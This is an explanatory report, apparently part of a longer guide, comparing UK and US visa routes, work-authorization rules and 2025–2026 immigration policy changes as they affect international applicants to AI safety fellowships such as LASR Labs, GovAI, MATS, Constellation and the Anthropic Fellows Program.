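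| | Indian visitor | American visitor | Either applicant on a GAE visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed | Visit visa | Electronic travel authorisation (ETA) | GAE visa |
| Fee, April 2026 | £135 | £20 | £340, plus any health surcharge |
| Sponsor | Not needed | Not needed | Required |
| Money to show | Enough for the stay | Enough for the stay | £1,270, or a sponsor's guarantee |
| Payment from a UK host | Reasonable travel and subsistence | Reasonable travel and subsistence | At least the minimum wage |
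| Longest stay | 6 months | 6 months | 12 or 24 months |

As a visitor, the American has little to do except apply online for an ETA and get it before going to the airport. Since February 25, 2026, airlines and other carriers have had to turn away travelers who need an ETA and don't have one, according to GCU, a Scottish university with a London campus. Pivotal's 2024 guide omits the ETA requirement, so an American who relied on the guide could miss a flight.

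The Indian applicant has to fill in a longer application, collect evidence and attend an appointment for fingerprints and a photograph. For summer 2026, Pivotal planned to announce its decisions by May 22, 38 days before the start. If a visit visa took three weeks, an Indian fellow would have had 17 days, until June 8, to gather bank statements and letters, finish the application and find and attend an appointment. Priority service, where available, could shorten the wait, but its £500 fee is more than three times the cost of the visa.

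On the GAE route, the two applicants follow almost the same process. A LASR offer on November 30 would come 42 days before the January 11 start. If the visa decision took three weeks, the fellow would have 21 days to get a certificate and apply. An offer on November 2 would leave 49 days. GovAI decides earlier, so even an offer on October 31 would leave 58 days.

The overarching sponsor has to approve the placement and issue a certificate within these 21 to 58 days, and neither LASR nor GovAI publishes how long its sponsor takes. The margins look comfortable next to those for the J-1, but that comparison leaves out the sponsor's time.

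The health surcharge is the least certain cost. The government's guide for applicants lists it as "usually £1,035 per year" but doesn't include the amount owed for a three-month stay. Fellows should check the amount before budgeting for it and ask whether the program will pay. Sponsors are not allowed to pass the cost of their licence on to the worker.

The American pays £320 more for a GAE visa than for a visit and can't travel at short notice. In return, they can accept a salary and may be able to move into a London job without going home first. The Indian applicant needs a visa on either route. For £205 more, the GAE visa gives them the same benefits, and they don't have to present the stipend as expenses. The GAE route seems clearly better for them if the program can find a sponsor in time.

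Some applicants can avoid both routes by getting their own work visa. The High Potential Individual visa, for recent graduates of leading universities outside the UK, does not require a sponsor. It costs £880 before the health surcharge, so it makes most sense for someone who already hopes to stay in the UK. It also lets applicants consider programs that offer no help with UK visas, such as MATS in London.

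### Research security clearance

Some foreign researchers also need clearance from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which the Foreign Office uses to vet people who will work on sensitive subjects. The certificate is free. The scheme could cover machine learning research, but most GAE fellows at independent programs probably don't need a certificate.

The Home Office set out the ATAS test in November 2025 in *Sponsor a Government Authorised Exchange Worker* (2025), and its list of changes for the April 2026 edition doesn't include ATAS. A GAE worker needs an ATAS certificate only if the sponsor is also licensed to sponsor students, the work is research at PhD level or above in a listed subject, the job has a listed occupation code, and the worker's nationality is not exempt. An internship organization is unlikely to hold a student licence, while a university normally has one.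 Two fellows doing identical research could therefore face different requirements if their sponsors differ.

Americans are exempt from ATAS clearance but Indians are not, so an Indian fellow with a university sponsor may need it. Imperial College London's *Government visa guidance* explains that researchers who need clearance must have it before the college can issue a certificate of sponsorship. The fellow would have to wait for clearance, the certificate and the visa in turn, which could easily take up the weeks between a November offer and a January start.

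Visitors may also need ATAS clearance. The University of Bristol tells people coming on visitor visas that they are responsible for checking whether they need it before they begin.

### New restrictions by nationality

In March 2026 the government temporarily suspended some student and work visas for certain nationalities, according to Immtell's *UK Immigration Rule Changes*. Before accepting a place, applicants of those nationalities would need to check whether the suspension covers the GAE visa, because a sponsor could not override a suspension.

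The same changes added Nicaragua and St Lucia to the list of countries whose citizens need a visa even for a short visit. A St Lucian who could previously have joined a visitor-route fellowship at short notice now has to apply in advance and attend an appointment, like the Indian applicant.

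## The Anthropic Fellows Program, which requires work authorization and does not sponsor visas

Unlike LASR Labs and GovAI, Anthropic does not help its fellows get a visa. To join the Anthropic Fellows Program, a person must already have full-time work authorization in the United States, the UK or Canada, or obtain it independently, and must be in that country for all four months. The program is now large enough for this requirement to affect many people. Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows when it launched the program, and now says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

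### The rule and where fellows work

For the cohort due to start in late September 2026, Anthropic offered shared offices in Berkeley and London, with mentors visiting both, and also accepted remote fellows anywhere in the US, UK or Canada. It has no shared office in Canada, so fellows there work remotely. Fellows have to stay in a country where they can legally work, so someone who can work only in the UK can use the London office but can't spend the program in Berkeley.

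The rule still applies for January 2027. In its newest posting, for the economics and policy track, Anthropic repeats the visa terms almost word for word but lists San Francisco as the only shared office. It also gives a stipend rate in euros, although permission to work in a euro country doesn't make an applicant eligible. Applicants to the safety track may want to check whether Berkeley and London are still available.

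| Cohort | Length | Work authorization | Where fellows work | Weekly stipend (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 6 months | US or UK, others case by case | Berkeley or London | $2,100 |
| October 2025 | 2 months, plus up to 4 more | US, UK or Canada | Berkeley or London; remote in the UK and Canada | $2,100 |
| May to September 2026 | 4 months | US, UK or Canada | Berkeley, London or remote | $3,850 |
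| January 2027, economics and policy | 4 months | US, UK or Canada | San Francisco or remote | $4,615 |

For its first cohort, Anthropic was willing to consider people based in other countries case by case. By August 2025, it had dropped that offer and added Canada to the eligible countries.

### Who qualifies

Citizens and permanent residents of the three countries qualify automatically. For everyone else, eligibility depends less on nationality than on current work authorization. For example, an Indian graduate of a London master's program who has a UK Graduate visa can join, but a French engineer in Paris without such a visa can't. MATS would help the same engineer get a J-1 visa for Berkeley.

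The rule also excludes some people who live and work a few miles from the offices. A software engineer in San Francisco on an H-1B can work only for an employer that has petitioned for them, so joining the program would require a new petition, which Anthropic doesn't offer. Someone in London on a Skilled Worker visa has a similar problem, because that visa allows only limited hours outside the sponsored job. Students on UK visas can usually work no more than 20 hours a week in term, and the program requires 40.

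Remote work helps people who qualify but don't want to move. An American in Ohio can keep their apartment, and a Canadian citizen who lives in Zurich can spend the four months at their parents' house in Ottawa. Remote work doesn't help an applicant in Lagos or Munich who isn't allowed to work in any of the three countries. Either of them could probably do the research from home, since fellows mostly use open-source models and public APIs (paid access to models over the internet). So the location rule probably has more to do with payroll and employment law than with access to Anthropic's own systems.

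### Students in the United States: CPT and OPT

International students at US universities usually hold an F-1 visa, which allows two kinds of work related to their degree. In August 2025 Anthropic told applicants that it could not sponsor visas but could support F-1 students who were eligible for either kind full-time. It didn't repeat the offer of support in its 2026 postings. Students with full-time permission probably still meet the work authorization requirement, but anyone who needs paperwork from the program may want to ask first.

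Curricular practical training, or CPT, is for students who haven't finished their degree. The work must be an integral part of the curriculum, such as a required internship or a course that gives credit for one, and most students must first complete a full academic year. The university approves CPT for a named employer and fixed dates without involving USCIS, so approval can take days or weeks instead of months. The obstacle is more often academic. A department with an internship course may easily approve four months of AI research, but other departments may have no way to do so. Twelve months of full-time CPT makes a student ineligible for OPT at that degree level, but one fellowship is much shorter.

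Optional practical training, or OPT, lets students work in their field for twelve months, and most use it after they graduate. They can apply without a job offer, but USCIS must approve the application and issue a work permit before they start work. This can take three months or more, though applicants can pay for a faster decision. The government has proposed new OPT fees.

F-1 students who graduate in December could miss the start of the January cohort if they wait for an offer before applying for OPT. *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from USC's Viterbi School of Engineering, recommends the program especially to students graduating in December. A student who finishes in mid-December can apply for OPT up to 90 days earlier, in mid-September, a month before Anthropic's October 18 application deadline. If the student waited for an offer on, say, November 20, and USCIS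 took three months, the permit would arrive around February 20. It makes more sense to apply for OPT before hearing from Anthropic. The student can use it for another job if the fellowship falls through, although graduates may spend no more than 90 days of their first year on OPT unemployed.

The USCIS holds on applications from some nationals can also stall an OPT permit. CPT avoids the problem because the university makes the decision.

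Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can extend OPT by 24 months. The employer must use E-Verify, a government system for checking work eligibility, and sign a training plan. The employer that signs must also provide the training. In 2025 a third-party "talent partner" employed the fellows while Anthropic's researchers mentored them, so it's not obvious which company could sign. These requirements don't apply during the first twelve months of OPT.

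### Visas that don't need an employer

People outside the US university system have better options in the UK and Canada. The table compares typical waiting times with the January 2027 schedule, which left 11 to 15 weeks between the application deadline and the start, depending on the day in January.

| Route | Who can use it | Typical wait | Realistic within one cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPT (US) | Current students whose course allows it | Days or weeks | Yes |
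| OPT (US) | Students finishing a degree | Up to 3 months or more | Yes, if they apply before getting an offer |
| Graduate visa (UK) | People in the UK who have just completed a degree there | Up to 8 weeks | Yes |
| High Potential Individual visa (UK) | Recent graduates of listed universities abroad | About 3 weeks from abroad | Yes |
| Youth Mobility Scheme (UK) | Young people from partner countries | About 3 weeks | Yes, for most partner countries |
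| Global Talent visa (UK) | Leaders and potential leaders in their field | Up to 8 weeks for an endorsement, then about 3 for the visa | Only with an early start |
| Post-graduation work permit (Canada) | Graduates of eligible Canadian institutions | Months, but most can work while they wait | Yes |
| Working holiday permit (Canada) | Young people from partner countries | Depends on an invitation | Only with an invitation already in hand |

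The High Potential Individual visa is the most useful of these for someone with no earlier connection to any of the three countries. Applicants must have earned their degree in the past five years from a university on the government's list for the year they earned it. The visa lasts two years, or three for people with a doctorate, which is ample time for a four-month fellowship and a job search. The £880 fee and £2,070 for two years of the health surcharge total £2,950. That is less than two weeks of the 2026 UK stipend of £2,310 a week, but the fellow has to pay it before the first stipend arrives.

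The Graduate visa is even easier for people who studied in the UK. It currently lasts two years for most graduates, and will last 18 months for those with a bachelor's or master's degree who apply on or after January 1, 2027. Both are long enough to cover the fellowship.

The Global Talent visa is harder to get because an approved body normally has to endorse the applicant as a leader or potential leader in their field. Applicants also need time to gather recommendation letters before the eight weeks begin. A machine learning researcher with good papers might manage it, but someone who waited for an offer before starting would probably miss a January cohort.

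Canada's open work permits, which let the holder work for almost any employer, are less predictable. Working holiday candidates wait in a pool until the government invites them, and Indian and Chinese citizens can't take part because their countries have no agreement with Canada that allows it.

The United States has no equivalent of the UK's High Potential Individual visa. Researchers with outstanding records can petition for their own green cards, but that usually takes more than a year. Partners of some visa holders can get open work permission. London or remote work in the UK is usually the realistic choice for a strong applicant from abroad who has never studied in the United States.

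These visas also require credentials that the program itself does not. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, experience in machine learning or published papers, and that it cares more about their ability to do research than about credentials. A self-taught programmer from Manchester can apply without credentials, but one from Nairobi would need a degree from a listed university, a recent degree from one of the three countries or an endorsement as a future leader, and is unlikely to have any of them.

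### From fellowship to full-time job

Unlike fellows, Anthropic's permanent staff can get visa sponsorship. The company retains an immigration lawyer and promises to make "every reasonable effort" for anyone who gets an offer, but warns that it can't succeed for every role or candidate. The same postings include both policies and note that the staff policy doesn't apply to fellows. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that the US government approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026.

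The difference matters because the fellowship often leads to a job. Anthropic said in its January 2026 posting that over 40% of earlier fellows received full-time offers. It later gave a range of 25% to 50%, presumably because the rate varied between cohorts. Its autumn 2026 figure is over 35%, but this counts past fellows who joined the company to work full-time on AI safety, so it isn't directly comparable with the share who got offers. If it held for all 200 fellows, about 70 would have joined Anthropic.

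A fellow with temporary work permission who later gets a job at Anthropic needs that permission to last only until the company can sponsor a visa. This should be straightforward for many UK fellows, because people on a Graduate or High Potential Individual visa can usually switch to a Skilled Worker visa without leaving the country. But Anthropic notes in its call for a separate residency for senior technical people that most of its full-time research roles require a move to San Francisco. A fellow in London who got one of those jobs would need a US visa, and Anthropic's lawyers would help.

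A fellow's OPT can run out before they can get an H-1B visa. Employers register candidates for the annual H-1B lottery in March, and the visas start in October. A fellow who starts a year of OPT in January 2027 and gets an offer in May, for example, has missed the March 2027 lottery, and their OPT runs out before the next one. A computer science graduate can cover the gap with the 24-month extension, which would be easier to get once Anthropic is the direct employer. A graduate in a field that doesn't qualify for the extension would need another visa.

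Someone without work authorization can still apply for a job at Anthropic, which would sponsor their visa. This is a realistic option for an experienced engineer, but it is much less useful to the people the program was designed for. They have ability but no record in AI safety, and the fellowship is how they would show employers what they can do.

### Why Anthropic might not sponsor fellows

Anthropic gives no reason for the rule in its postings, so the explanations here are inference.

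The program probably doesn't sponsor visas mainly because of the fellows' legal status. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it would not officially employ them. A related program for experts in fields such as philosophy and law, described in Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, engages fellows through an employer of record, a company that legally employs people and runs their payroll while another organization directs their work. For an ordinary work visa, that company would have to petition for someone whose research it has nothing to do with. This makes it difficult for Anthropic to extend its staff visa policy to fellows.

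Not employing fellows doesn't rule out exchange visas. MATS and LASR Labs may not employ their fellows either, yet they bring them in, and both seem to rely on outside sponsors. Anthropic may have a particular reason to avoid the J-1 exchange visa, because its two-year home residence rule would be a serious drawback for a program that hires so many of its fellows.

Cost seems a weak explanation for not sponsoring visas. At the 2026 rate, a US fellow receives about $65,000 in stipend over four months and about $60,000 in computing. Visa fees, and even a few thousand dollars for a sponsor's services, would add little to that. Anthropic also pays relocation costs for people who move within the United States for *Prospective Fellows*, its year-long program that places people in mission-driven organizations, but that program also requires permission to work without an employer's sponsorship. Staff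 time and legal risk may matter more than the fees.

Speed was a better reason not to sponsor visas in 2025 than it is now. Anthropic aimed to make offers for the October 2025 cohort by early October and to begin matching fellows with mentors in the middle or end of the month, which left too little time for anyone to get a J-1. The Conceptual Reasoning fellowship leaves 53 days between its last planned offers on November 20 and its start on January 12. If a sponsor took four weeks to issue the J-1 papers, a fellow would have 25 days to get a visa, over Christmas, which is tight. But the main program now reviews applications on a rolling basis and lets some fellows start at other times, so a sponsored fellow could begin a month or two late.

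Anthropic set the rule before applications for the first cohort closed on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, so recent US immigration policy can't explain the rule's origin, though it may be a reason to keep the rule. According to Rahman, Anthropic has warned investors that the government could take "targeted immigration or visa actions" against the company's personnel because of its positions on AI policy. Anthropic might therefore not want to add dozens of short-term visas to the ones it already manages.

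The amount of talent lost to this rule is hard to estimate. Roughly half of MATS fellows are international, but some of them already have permission to work in the US or UK, so Anthropic's rule would exclude a smaller share. The program also fills its places with other people, so the loss is only the difference between those fellows and the people the rule excluded. If the program is very selective, that difference may be small for most places. It could be large for a few, and in research a few people often account for much of the value.

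The UK would be the cheapest place for Anthropic to test visa sponsorship for fellows. The company already has a London office for them, and its stipend easily meets the pay rule for a Government Authorised Exchange visa. Anthropic would still need an overarching sponsor whose scheme fits people from unusual backgrounds, and finding one may be the hardest step.

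## How US immigration rules changed in 2025 and 2026

Immigration rules often change between the time people apply to a fellowship and the time they travel. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on September 6, 2026, nine days before the US government was due to put fixed end dates on J-1 stays. A federal judge blocked the change on September 14 and struck it down on November 16, around the time MATS was sending offers. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a judgment like this, so it has until January 15, four days before the cohort starts on January 19.

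A wider set of US entry bans took effect on January 1, 2026, four days before MATS's winter cohort began. A Nigerian who had an offer but no visa by then would have lost the chance to get one.

The table shows the main changes and whether each affects a twelve-week main phase, an extension of up to a year, or a later job in the United States.

| Change | Date | Latest status | Main phase | Extension | Later job |
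|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry bans, now 39 countries | June 2025, widened January 2026 | In force | Yes | Yes | Yes, for about half the countries |
| Pause in student and exchange visa interviews | May 2025 | Ended June 2025 | Delayed J-1s | Delayed J-1s | No |
| Social media checks | June 2025 | In force | Yes, for J-1s | Yes, for J-1s | Yes |
| $100,000 H-1B charge | September 2025 | Blocked in court | No | No | Yes |
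| Hold on applications from listed nationals inside the US | December 2025 | Struck down June 2026 | Some fellows | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed stays for F and J visas | July 2026 | Struck down November 2026 | Hardly | Yes | Through OPT |
| New grounds for ending a J-1 | July 2026 | Proposed | Yes | Yes | No |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | August 2026 | Proposed | No | No | Yes |
| $70,000 and $30,000 OPT fees | October 2026 | Proposed | Fellows on OPT | Fellows on OPT | Yes |

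### Entry bans by nationality

President Trump restricted entry for nationals of 19 countries in June 2025 and signed a second proclamation expanding the restrictions on December 16. The expanded bans took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *From Palestine To Syria, Trump Expands US Travel Ban To 39 Countries* (Amin, 2025). They were still in force on September 1, when the Council on Foreign Relations updated *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*.

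The December proclamation treats the countries in different ways:

- **No entry on any ordinary visa:** Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, Burma, Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Laos, Libya, Mali, Niger, the Republic of the Congo, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria and Yemen, as well as people traveling on Palestinian Authority documents.
- **No visitor, student, exchange or immigrant visas:** Angola, Antigua and Barbuda, Benin, Burundi, Côte d'Ivoire, Cuba, Dominica, Gabon, The Gambia, Malawi, Mauritania, Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Togo, Tonga, Venezuela, Zambia and Zimbabwe.
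- **No immigrant visas only:** Turkmenistan.

The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *USA imposes full travel ban on Sierra Leoneans* (2025) quotes the clause that suspends Sierra Leoneans' entry "as immigrants and as non-immigrants". The clause makes no exception for short stays such as a three-month fellowship.

Citizens of partial-ban countries such as Nigeria can't get the B-1 or J-1 visa that a twelve-week fellowship would require, but the H-1B isn't suspended. In principle, a San Francisco company could hire a Nigerian engineer whom MATS couldn't bring to Berkeley for three months. That doesn't help most applicants, because fellowships are for people who don't yet have that kind of job offer.

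The proclamation exempts permanent residents, people who already held a valid visa when it took effect, and dual nationals traveling on the passport of an unlisted country, such as a Nigerian-British fellow using a British passport.

In January 2026 the government also stopped issuing immigrant visas to nationals of 75 countries, including Brazil and Russia. These visas lead to permanent residence, so the pause affected fellows' later careers rather than their fellowships. A federal court struck it down in August.

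**People already in the country.** A student from a listed country who was already in the United States could avoid the entry ban by not leaving. But USCIS had also stopped deciding applications from nationals of these countries. Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal court vacates USCIS policies pausing immigration benefits* lists work permits and extensions among the frozen applications. An F-1 student from Togo could therefore win a place at Anthropic and then wait indefinitely for the OPT permit needed to accept it, while a Ghanaian classmate would not face the hold.

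A federal judge in Rhode Island struck down the holds on June 5, 2026. USCIS has told staff to treat the policies as though they were not in effect (*Court Order on Hold Policies*, 2026, last updated June 12). The government planned to appeal and ask for the order to be suspended, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘No Excuse’ to Continue Hold on Immigration Benefits, Judge Says* (2026). A higher court could bring the holds back, so affected students should check with their university's international office before relying on a new permit.

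### Interviews, social media and fees

In May 2025 the State Department stopped scheduling new interviews for student and exchange visas. The pause was partly meant to give officials time to plan a broader review of applicants' online presence, according to The Scientist's *US Could Lose 7 Billion Dollars and Invaluable Research Talent*. Appointments resumed in June, about three weeks later, and the department told applicants for these visas to make their social media profiles public. It extended the online review to H-1B applicants in December 2025.

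A three-week pause matters less to a student starting a degree in September than to a fellow with 32 to 50 days to get a visa, who could lose more than half of that time. The pause didn't cover B-1 interviews or ESTA, which helped fellows using the visitor route, including those MATS was still sending that way. MATS now uses the J-1, so a future pause in exchange visas would stop its new fellows from abroad.

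Since September 2025, the State Department has told applicants for temporary visas to interview in the country where they live or hold citizenship, so fellows can no longer count on interviewing wherever the wait is shortest.

The new charges at this stage are smaller than those for jobs. The ESTA fee rose from $21 to $40 in September 2025. Congress also created a $250 "visa integrity fee" for temporary visas, including the B-1 and J-1. Travelers can reclaim this fee if they obey the terms of their visa. Consulates did not start collecting it immediately, so applicants should check whether theirs does now.

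Under a twelve-month pilot that began on August 20, 2025, consular officers could require B-1 and B-2 visa applicants from certain countries to post a bond of $5,000, $10,000 or $15,000, which they get back if they leave on time. The pilot didn't apply to J-1 visas. Fellows planning to use a visitor visa should check whether the government still requires bonds from their country, since few people between jobs can easily spare $15,000 for several months.

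### The fixed-stay rule that never took effect

F and J visitors normally enter the United States for "duration of status", meaning they can stay as long as they follow the terms of their program, with no fixed end date on their entry record. On July 17, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a rule to admit them only until their program ends, for at most four years. The Brown Daily Herald's *New federal rule caps visa durations for international students, scholars* (2026) adds that visitors would have had 30 days to leave after their program ended.

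The four-year limit, which got most of the attention, hardly matters to a fellow, but the rule would also have made it harder to extend a program. A J-1 sponsor can currently extend a fellow's program by updating SEVIS and issuing a new DS-2019, as long as the total stays within the maximum for the category. Under the rule, a fellow whose extension ran past the original end date, such as a MATS fellow who won a place in the extension phase, would also have had to apply to USCIS for more time. A MATS fellow who went home after twelve weeks would barely have been affected.

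Students on OPT would have faced a similar problem. Many would have needed an extension of stay as well as a work permit, which could have delayed their start dates, according to Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026). Delays would have been a bigger problem for fellowships than for employers, because an employer can often move a start date but a fellowship can't hold up its cohort for one person.

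DHS argued that fixed dates would give officers set times to check that people were following the rules, which would help prevent fraud and protect national security. University associations and unions sued on August 18. According to NAFSA (2026), an association of international educators and one of the plaintiffs, the judge found that DHS had not adequately considered using the enforcement tools it already has in SEVIS. He also held that the limits on changing schools and programs exceeded the department's legal authority. On November 16 he vacated the entire rule, so it has no legal effect.

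J-1 fellows therefore still have no fixed admission date, and their sponsors can still handle ordinary extensions without USCIS. University and law-firm notices written in July and August can give the opposite impression because the rule was then due to begin on September 15.

The government can still appeal. Two days after the ruling, the Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026) reported that it was not yet known whether DHS would appeal or ask a court to suspend the ruling. If a court suspended it, the rule could take effect while a cohort was in Berkeley. Fellows who hope for an extension could ask their sponsor at the start whether the first DS-2019 can cover a longer period, though the sponsor would probably need proof of funding for all of that time.

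### The proposal on ending J-1 participation

On July 30 the State Department proposed new rules on ending J-1 visits early. They would apply to individual visitors and wouldn't close exchange programs or remove sponsors. Sponsors would have to end the participation of anyone who gave false or incomplete information in their application or during the program (Federal Register, 2026). The department can already end a visit for unauthorized employment. The proposal would also let it do so for false or incomplete information, or because the government had revoked the person's visa with immediate effect.

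Someone accused of unauthorized work or false statements would get at least 30 days' notice and 10 days to object in writing. They couldn't argue hardship, and an official's decision would be final within the department. Someone with a revoked visa wouldn't get this notice and would have to leave immediately.

A fellow who does side work without the sponsor's approval, such as writing code for a US client on weekends, could lose their status and the rest of the fellowship whether or not the proposal becomes final. The proposal makes an exception for activities that suit the visitor's category, such as a scholar's paid lecture.

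The proposal also sets a deadline for requesting extra time beyond the maximum length of a J-1 category. The department would have to receive the supporting documents at least three months before the extra time began, with no exceptions. Research scholars can stay for up to five years, so a MATS fellow in that category wouldn't need extra time. An intern, limited to 12 months, would need it to complete the twelve-week main phase and a full year's extension of the fellowship.

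Sponsors and the department rarely end a J-1 visit early. They ended just over 1,700 J-1 records in 2024, about 30 of them for unauthorized work. Comments on the proposal closed on September 28, and the department said it would publish a final rule as soon as possible after reviewing them.

### Fees for OPT and doubts about CPT

Proposed fees for Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets international students work in the US, could do more damage than any other proposal to programs that require work authorization. On October 8, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. Schools would have to pay before recommending a student but could pass the cost on to the student or employer, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Certified Schools’ First OPT Recommendations* (2026). The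 fees would total $100,000 for a science graduate who used the ordinary year and the 24-month extension.

A US fellow at Anthropic received a stipend of about $65,000 for four months in 2026, which is less than the first fee. The graduate could use the rest of the OPT year for a job, but few universities seem likely to pay $70,000 so that a former student can try out a new field. Anthropic could pay it for a few people. A smaller program would probably have to stop accepting fellows on OPT.

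DHS says the fees would combat fraud and protect US workers. It calls OPT a "pipeline for cheap foreign labor" in a statement quoted in *Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students to work* (Ma and Hollingsworth, 2026). O'Brien (2026) argues in *Closing America's Front Door* that fees this large would essentially destroy the program. O'Brien works for IFP, which campaigns for more skilled immigration, but the prediction seems plausible given who would have to pay.

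The comment period on the proposal closed on November 9. The proposal should not affect students who already have an OPT permit for Anthropic's January cohort, unless a final rule includes something unexpected. People who graduate in spring 2027 have more reason to worry, and applying early might help them if DHS decides quickly.

The proposed fees don't apply to CPT, the work permission for students who haven't finished their degree. However, Nixon Peabody's *DHS signals heightened scrutiny of CPT programs* (2026) advises universities to review optional and elective internships and check whether the work is integral to a curriculum required of all students. It also warns that the officials who approve CPT could face personal consequences for mistakes. An elective internship course was one of the easier ways for a student to join a fellowship, and a cautious official may now refuse to approve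 CPT on that basis.

### The H-1B charge and its replacement

In September 2025 a proclamation imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. This did not affect fellowships themselves, but it did affect what fellows could do next, especially those who went home after the program and then received an offer from a Berkeley employer.

A federal court struck down the fee in June 2026, and an appeals court upheld the decision. By late August the government was not enforcing it, according to Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026). On September 18 the president issued another proclamation, also titled *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (The White House, 2026). A second judge blocked the fee later that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026).

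DHS has proposed a separate H-1B fee of $103,265 that doesn't rely on the president's power to restrict entry. It calculated the fee by dividing about $8.78 billion in costs at six federal agencies by the 85,000 petitions it expects each year under the H-1B limit. The law firm Ogletree (2026) writes that the fee would apply to petitions filed in 2027 if DHS finalizes the rule, and expects legal challenges. An employer that enters a fellow in the March 2027 lottery may therefore not yet know whether the visa will cost several thousand dollars or more than $100,000.

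Unlike the first fee, the proposed replacement H-1B fee would cover people changing from a student visa inside the country. It wouldn't apply to extensions or changes of employer, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026). Universities and certain nonprofit research organizations would be exempt, according to AACOM's *Higher Education Exempt from DHS-Proposed $103,265 H-1B Fee* (2026).

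That exemption could change where former fellows work. A university lab could hire one at the usual cost, and a nonprofit whose main activity is AI safety research might be able to as well. Anthropic would have to pay more, which it could probably afford for someone it really wanted, but a startup founded by MATS alumni probably couldn't.

### The National Academies survey

The best-known figures on visa trouble among researchers come from a survey for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. *Experiences applying for a short-term visa to visit the United States* (Hager, 2024) reports answers collected between September 13 and October 31, 2024. The Academies invited researchers through partner academies and scientific societies. Of the 1,465 people who started the survey, 1,273 were eligible. Most worked in academia, and a third were physicists.

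Respondents described their most recent application for a short visit, usually of less than six months. Of the 775 who answered the question on difficulties, 34% had none, 38% had trouble scheduling an interview, and 12% gave up because they couldn't get an interview before their travel date. Respondents could select more than one problem, so the last two groups may overlap.

Nationality made a large difference. Without citizens of China and India, the share who had trouble scheduling falls to 31% and the share who ran out of time falls to 11%. By subtraction, the figures for the 206 respondents from those two countries were about 55% and 17%.

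These numbers are useful to fellows mainly as a warning about interviews, because most respondents wanted to attend a conference and 70% had applied for a B-1 or B-2 visa, while a MATS fellow now needs a J-1. Among J-1 applicants, 63% got the visa in time, compared with 51% of B-1 and B-2 applicants. The J-1 applicants may have done better because they had a sponsor, but they may also have come from different countries or had more experience of US visas.

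The survey also doesn't show whether six weeks is enough time to get a visa, because the shortest waiting time it listed was "less than 3 months", which 56% of respondents chose. People who applied at most a month before traveling were more likely to get the visa in time (82%) than those who applied five to seven months ahead (47%). This is presumably because people who know that their consulate is slow apply early and those who expect an easy process apply later, not because applying late helps.

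Hager warns that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, and that recruiting through established networks may overstate researchers' success in getting visas. These biases could push the results in opposite directions. Only 15% of respondents were under 30 and 7% worked in computer science, so many fellows would have less experience and fewer institutional contacts than the typical respondent.

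The survey also predates every rule in this section's table. Daniel (2025), in *STEM Professionals Face Hurdles Procuring US Visas, Report Finds*, makes the same point about the Trump administration's policies. Respondents described applications from the previous ten years, including the pandemic. Interview queues may have become better or worse since then, but an interview no longer helps a national of a banned country.

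### Signs of the effect on fellows

MATS, Anthropic and GovAI don't say in their calls for applications how many selected fellows can't come because of visa problems. A program that loses someone can usually offer the place to the next candidate, so the cohort still looks full. The effect of the rule changes on AI safety fellowships therefore has to be estimated from similar groups.

In a 2026 survey of 1,000 US researchers supported by the National Institutes of Health, 14% reported that immigration policies had forced scientists, students or postdocs to turn down offers from labs like theirs (Ostertag, 2026, *13 Percent of NIH Researchers Reported That Their Labs Lost Researchers*). This is the share of researchers who reported a loss, not the share of candidates who turned down offers. Still, the survey is more recent than the Academies survey and concerns people choosing whether to move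 for research.

*U.S. Visa Bureaucracy and Its Burdens Among Early Career Scholars* reports a survey of more than 700 international postdocs at Harvard Medical School and its affiliates, whose position is closer to that of a fellow who has already moved. Over 40% of respondents had spent more than a month in their home country to renew a US visa, and 5% had spent more than six months. Asian researchers had longer delays than Europeans. A fellow on a twelve-week program can stay in Berkeley until it ends, but during a year's extension, someone whose visa has expired may have to choose between missing a family wedding and risking several months away from their project.

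## Constellation in Berkeley and the value of being near mentors and employers

Constellation runs a shared research center in Berkeley that hosts many AI safety organizations, and it brings in fellows to work among them for months at a time. It designs its programs on the assumption that people can't do a fellowship equally well from home. If they could, visa problems would matter much less. Whether the trip is worth a visa application depends on what fellows gain from working in the same place as their mentors, peers and likely employers.

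### Two programs in one office

Constellation takes a new cohort of Visiting Fellows each quarter, for three to six months. Fellows must already work full-time on AI safety or something closely related, and they continue that work in Berkeley. In 2024 they included a GovAI research fellow and the director of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, according to Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*. The program has no mandatory activities, but Constellation expects fellows in the office at least three days a week on average and doesn't allow remote participation. Constellation considers working alongside more than 100 researchers and experts one of the program's main benefits.

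The Astra Fellowship is for people who want to move into AI safety or start an organization in it. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, each fellow meets weekly with a senior mentor and with a research manager. The office also gets more than 300 visits a week from people in the field, though some are presumably repeat visits. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* offers machine learning researchers the same terms, plus up to $15,000 a month for computing.

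| | Visiting Fellowship | Astra Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 to 6 months | 5 months (current cohort: September 2026 to February 2027) |
| Work | The fellow's existing research | Usually a project with a mentor |
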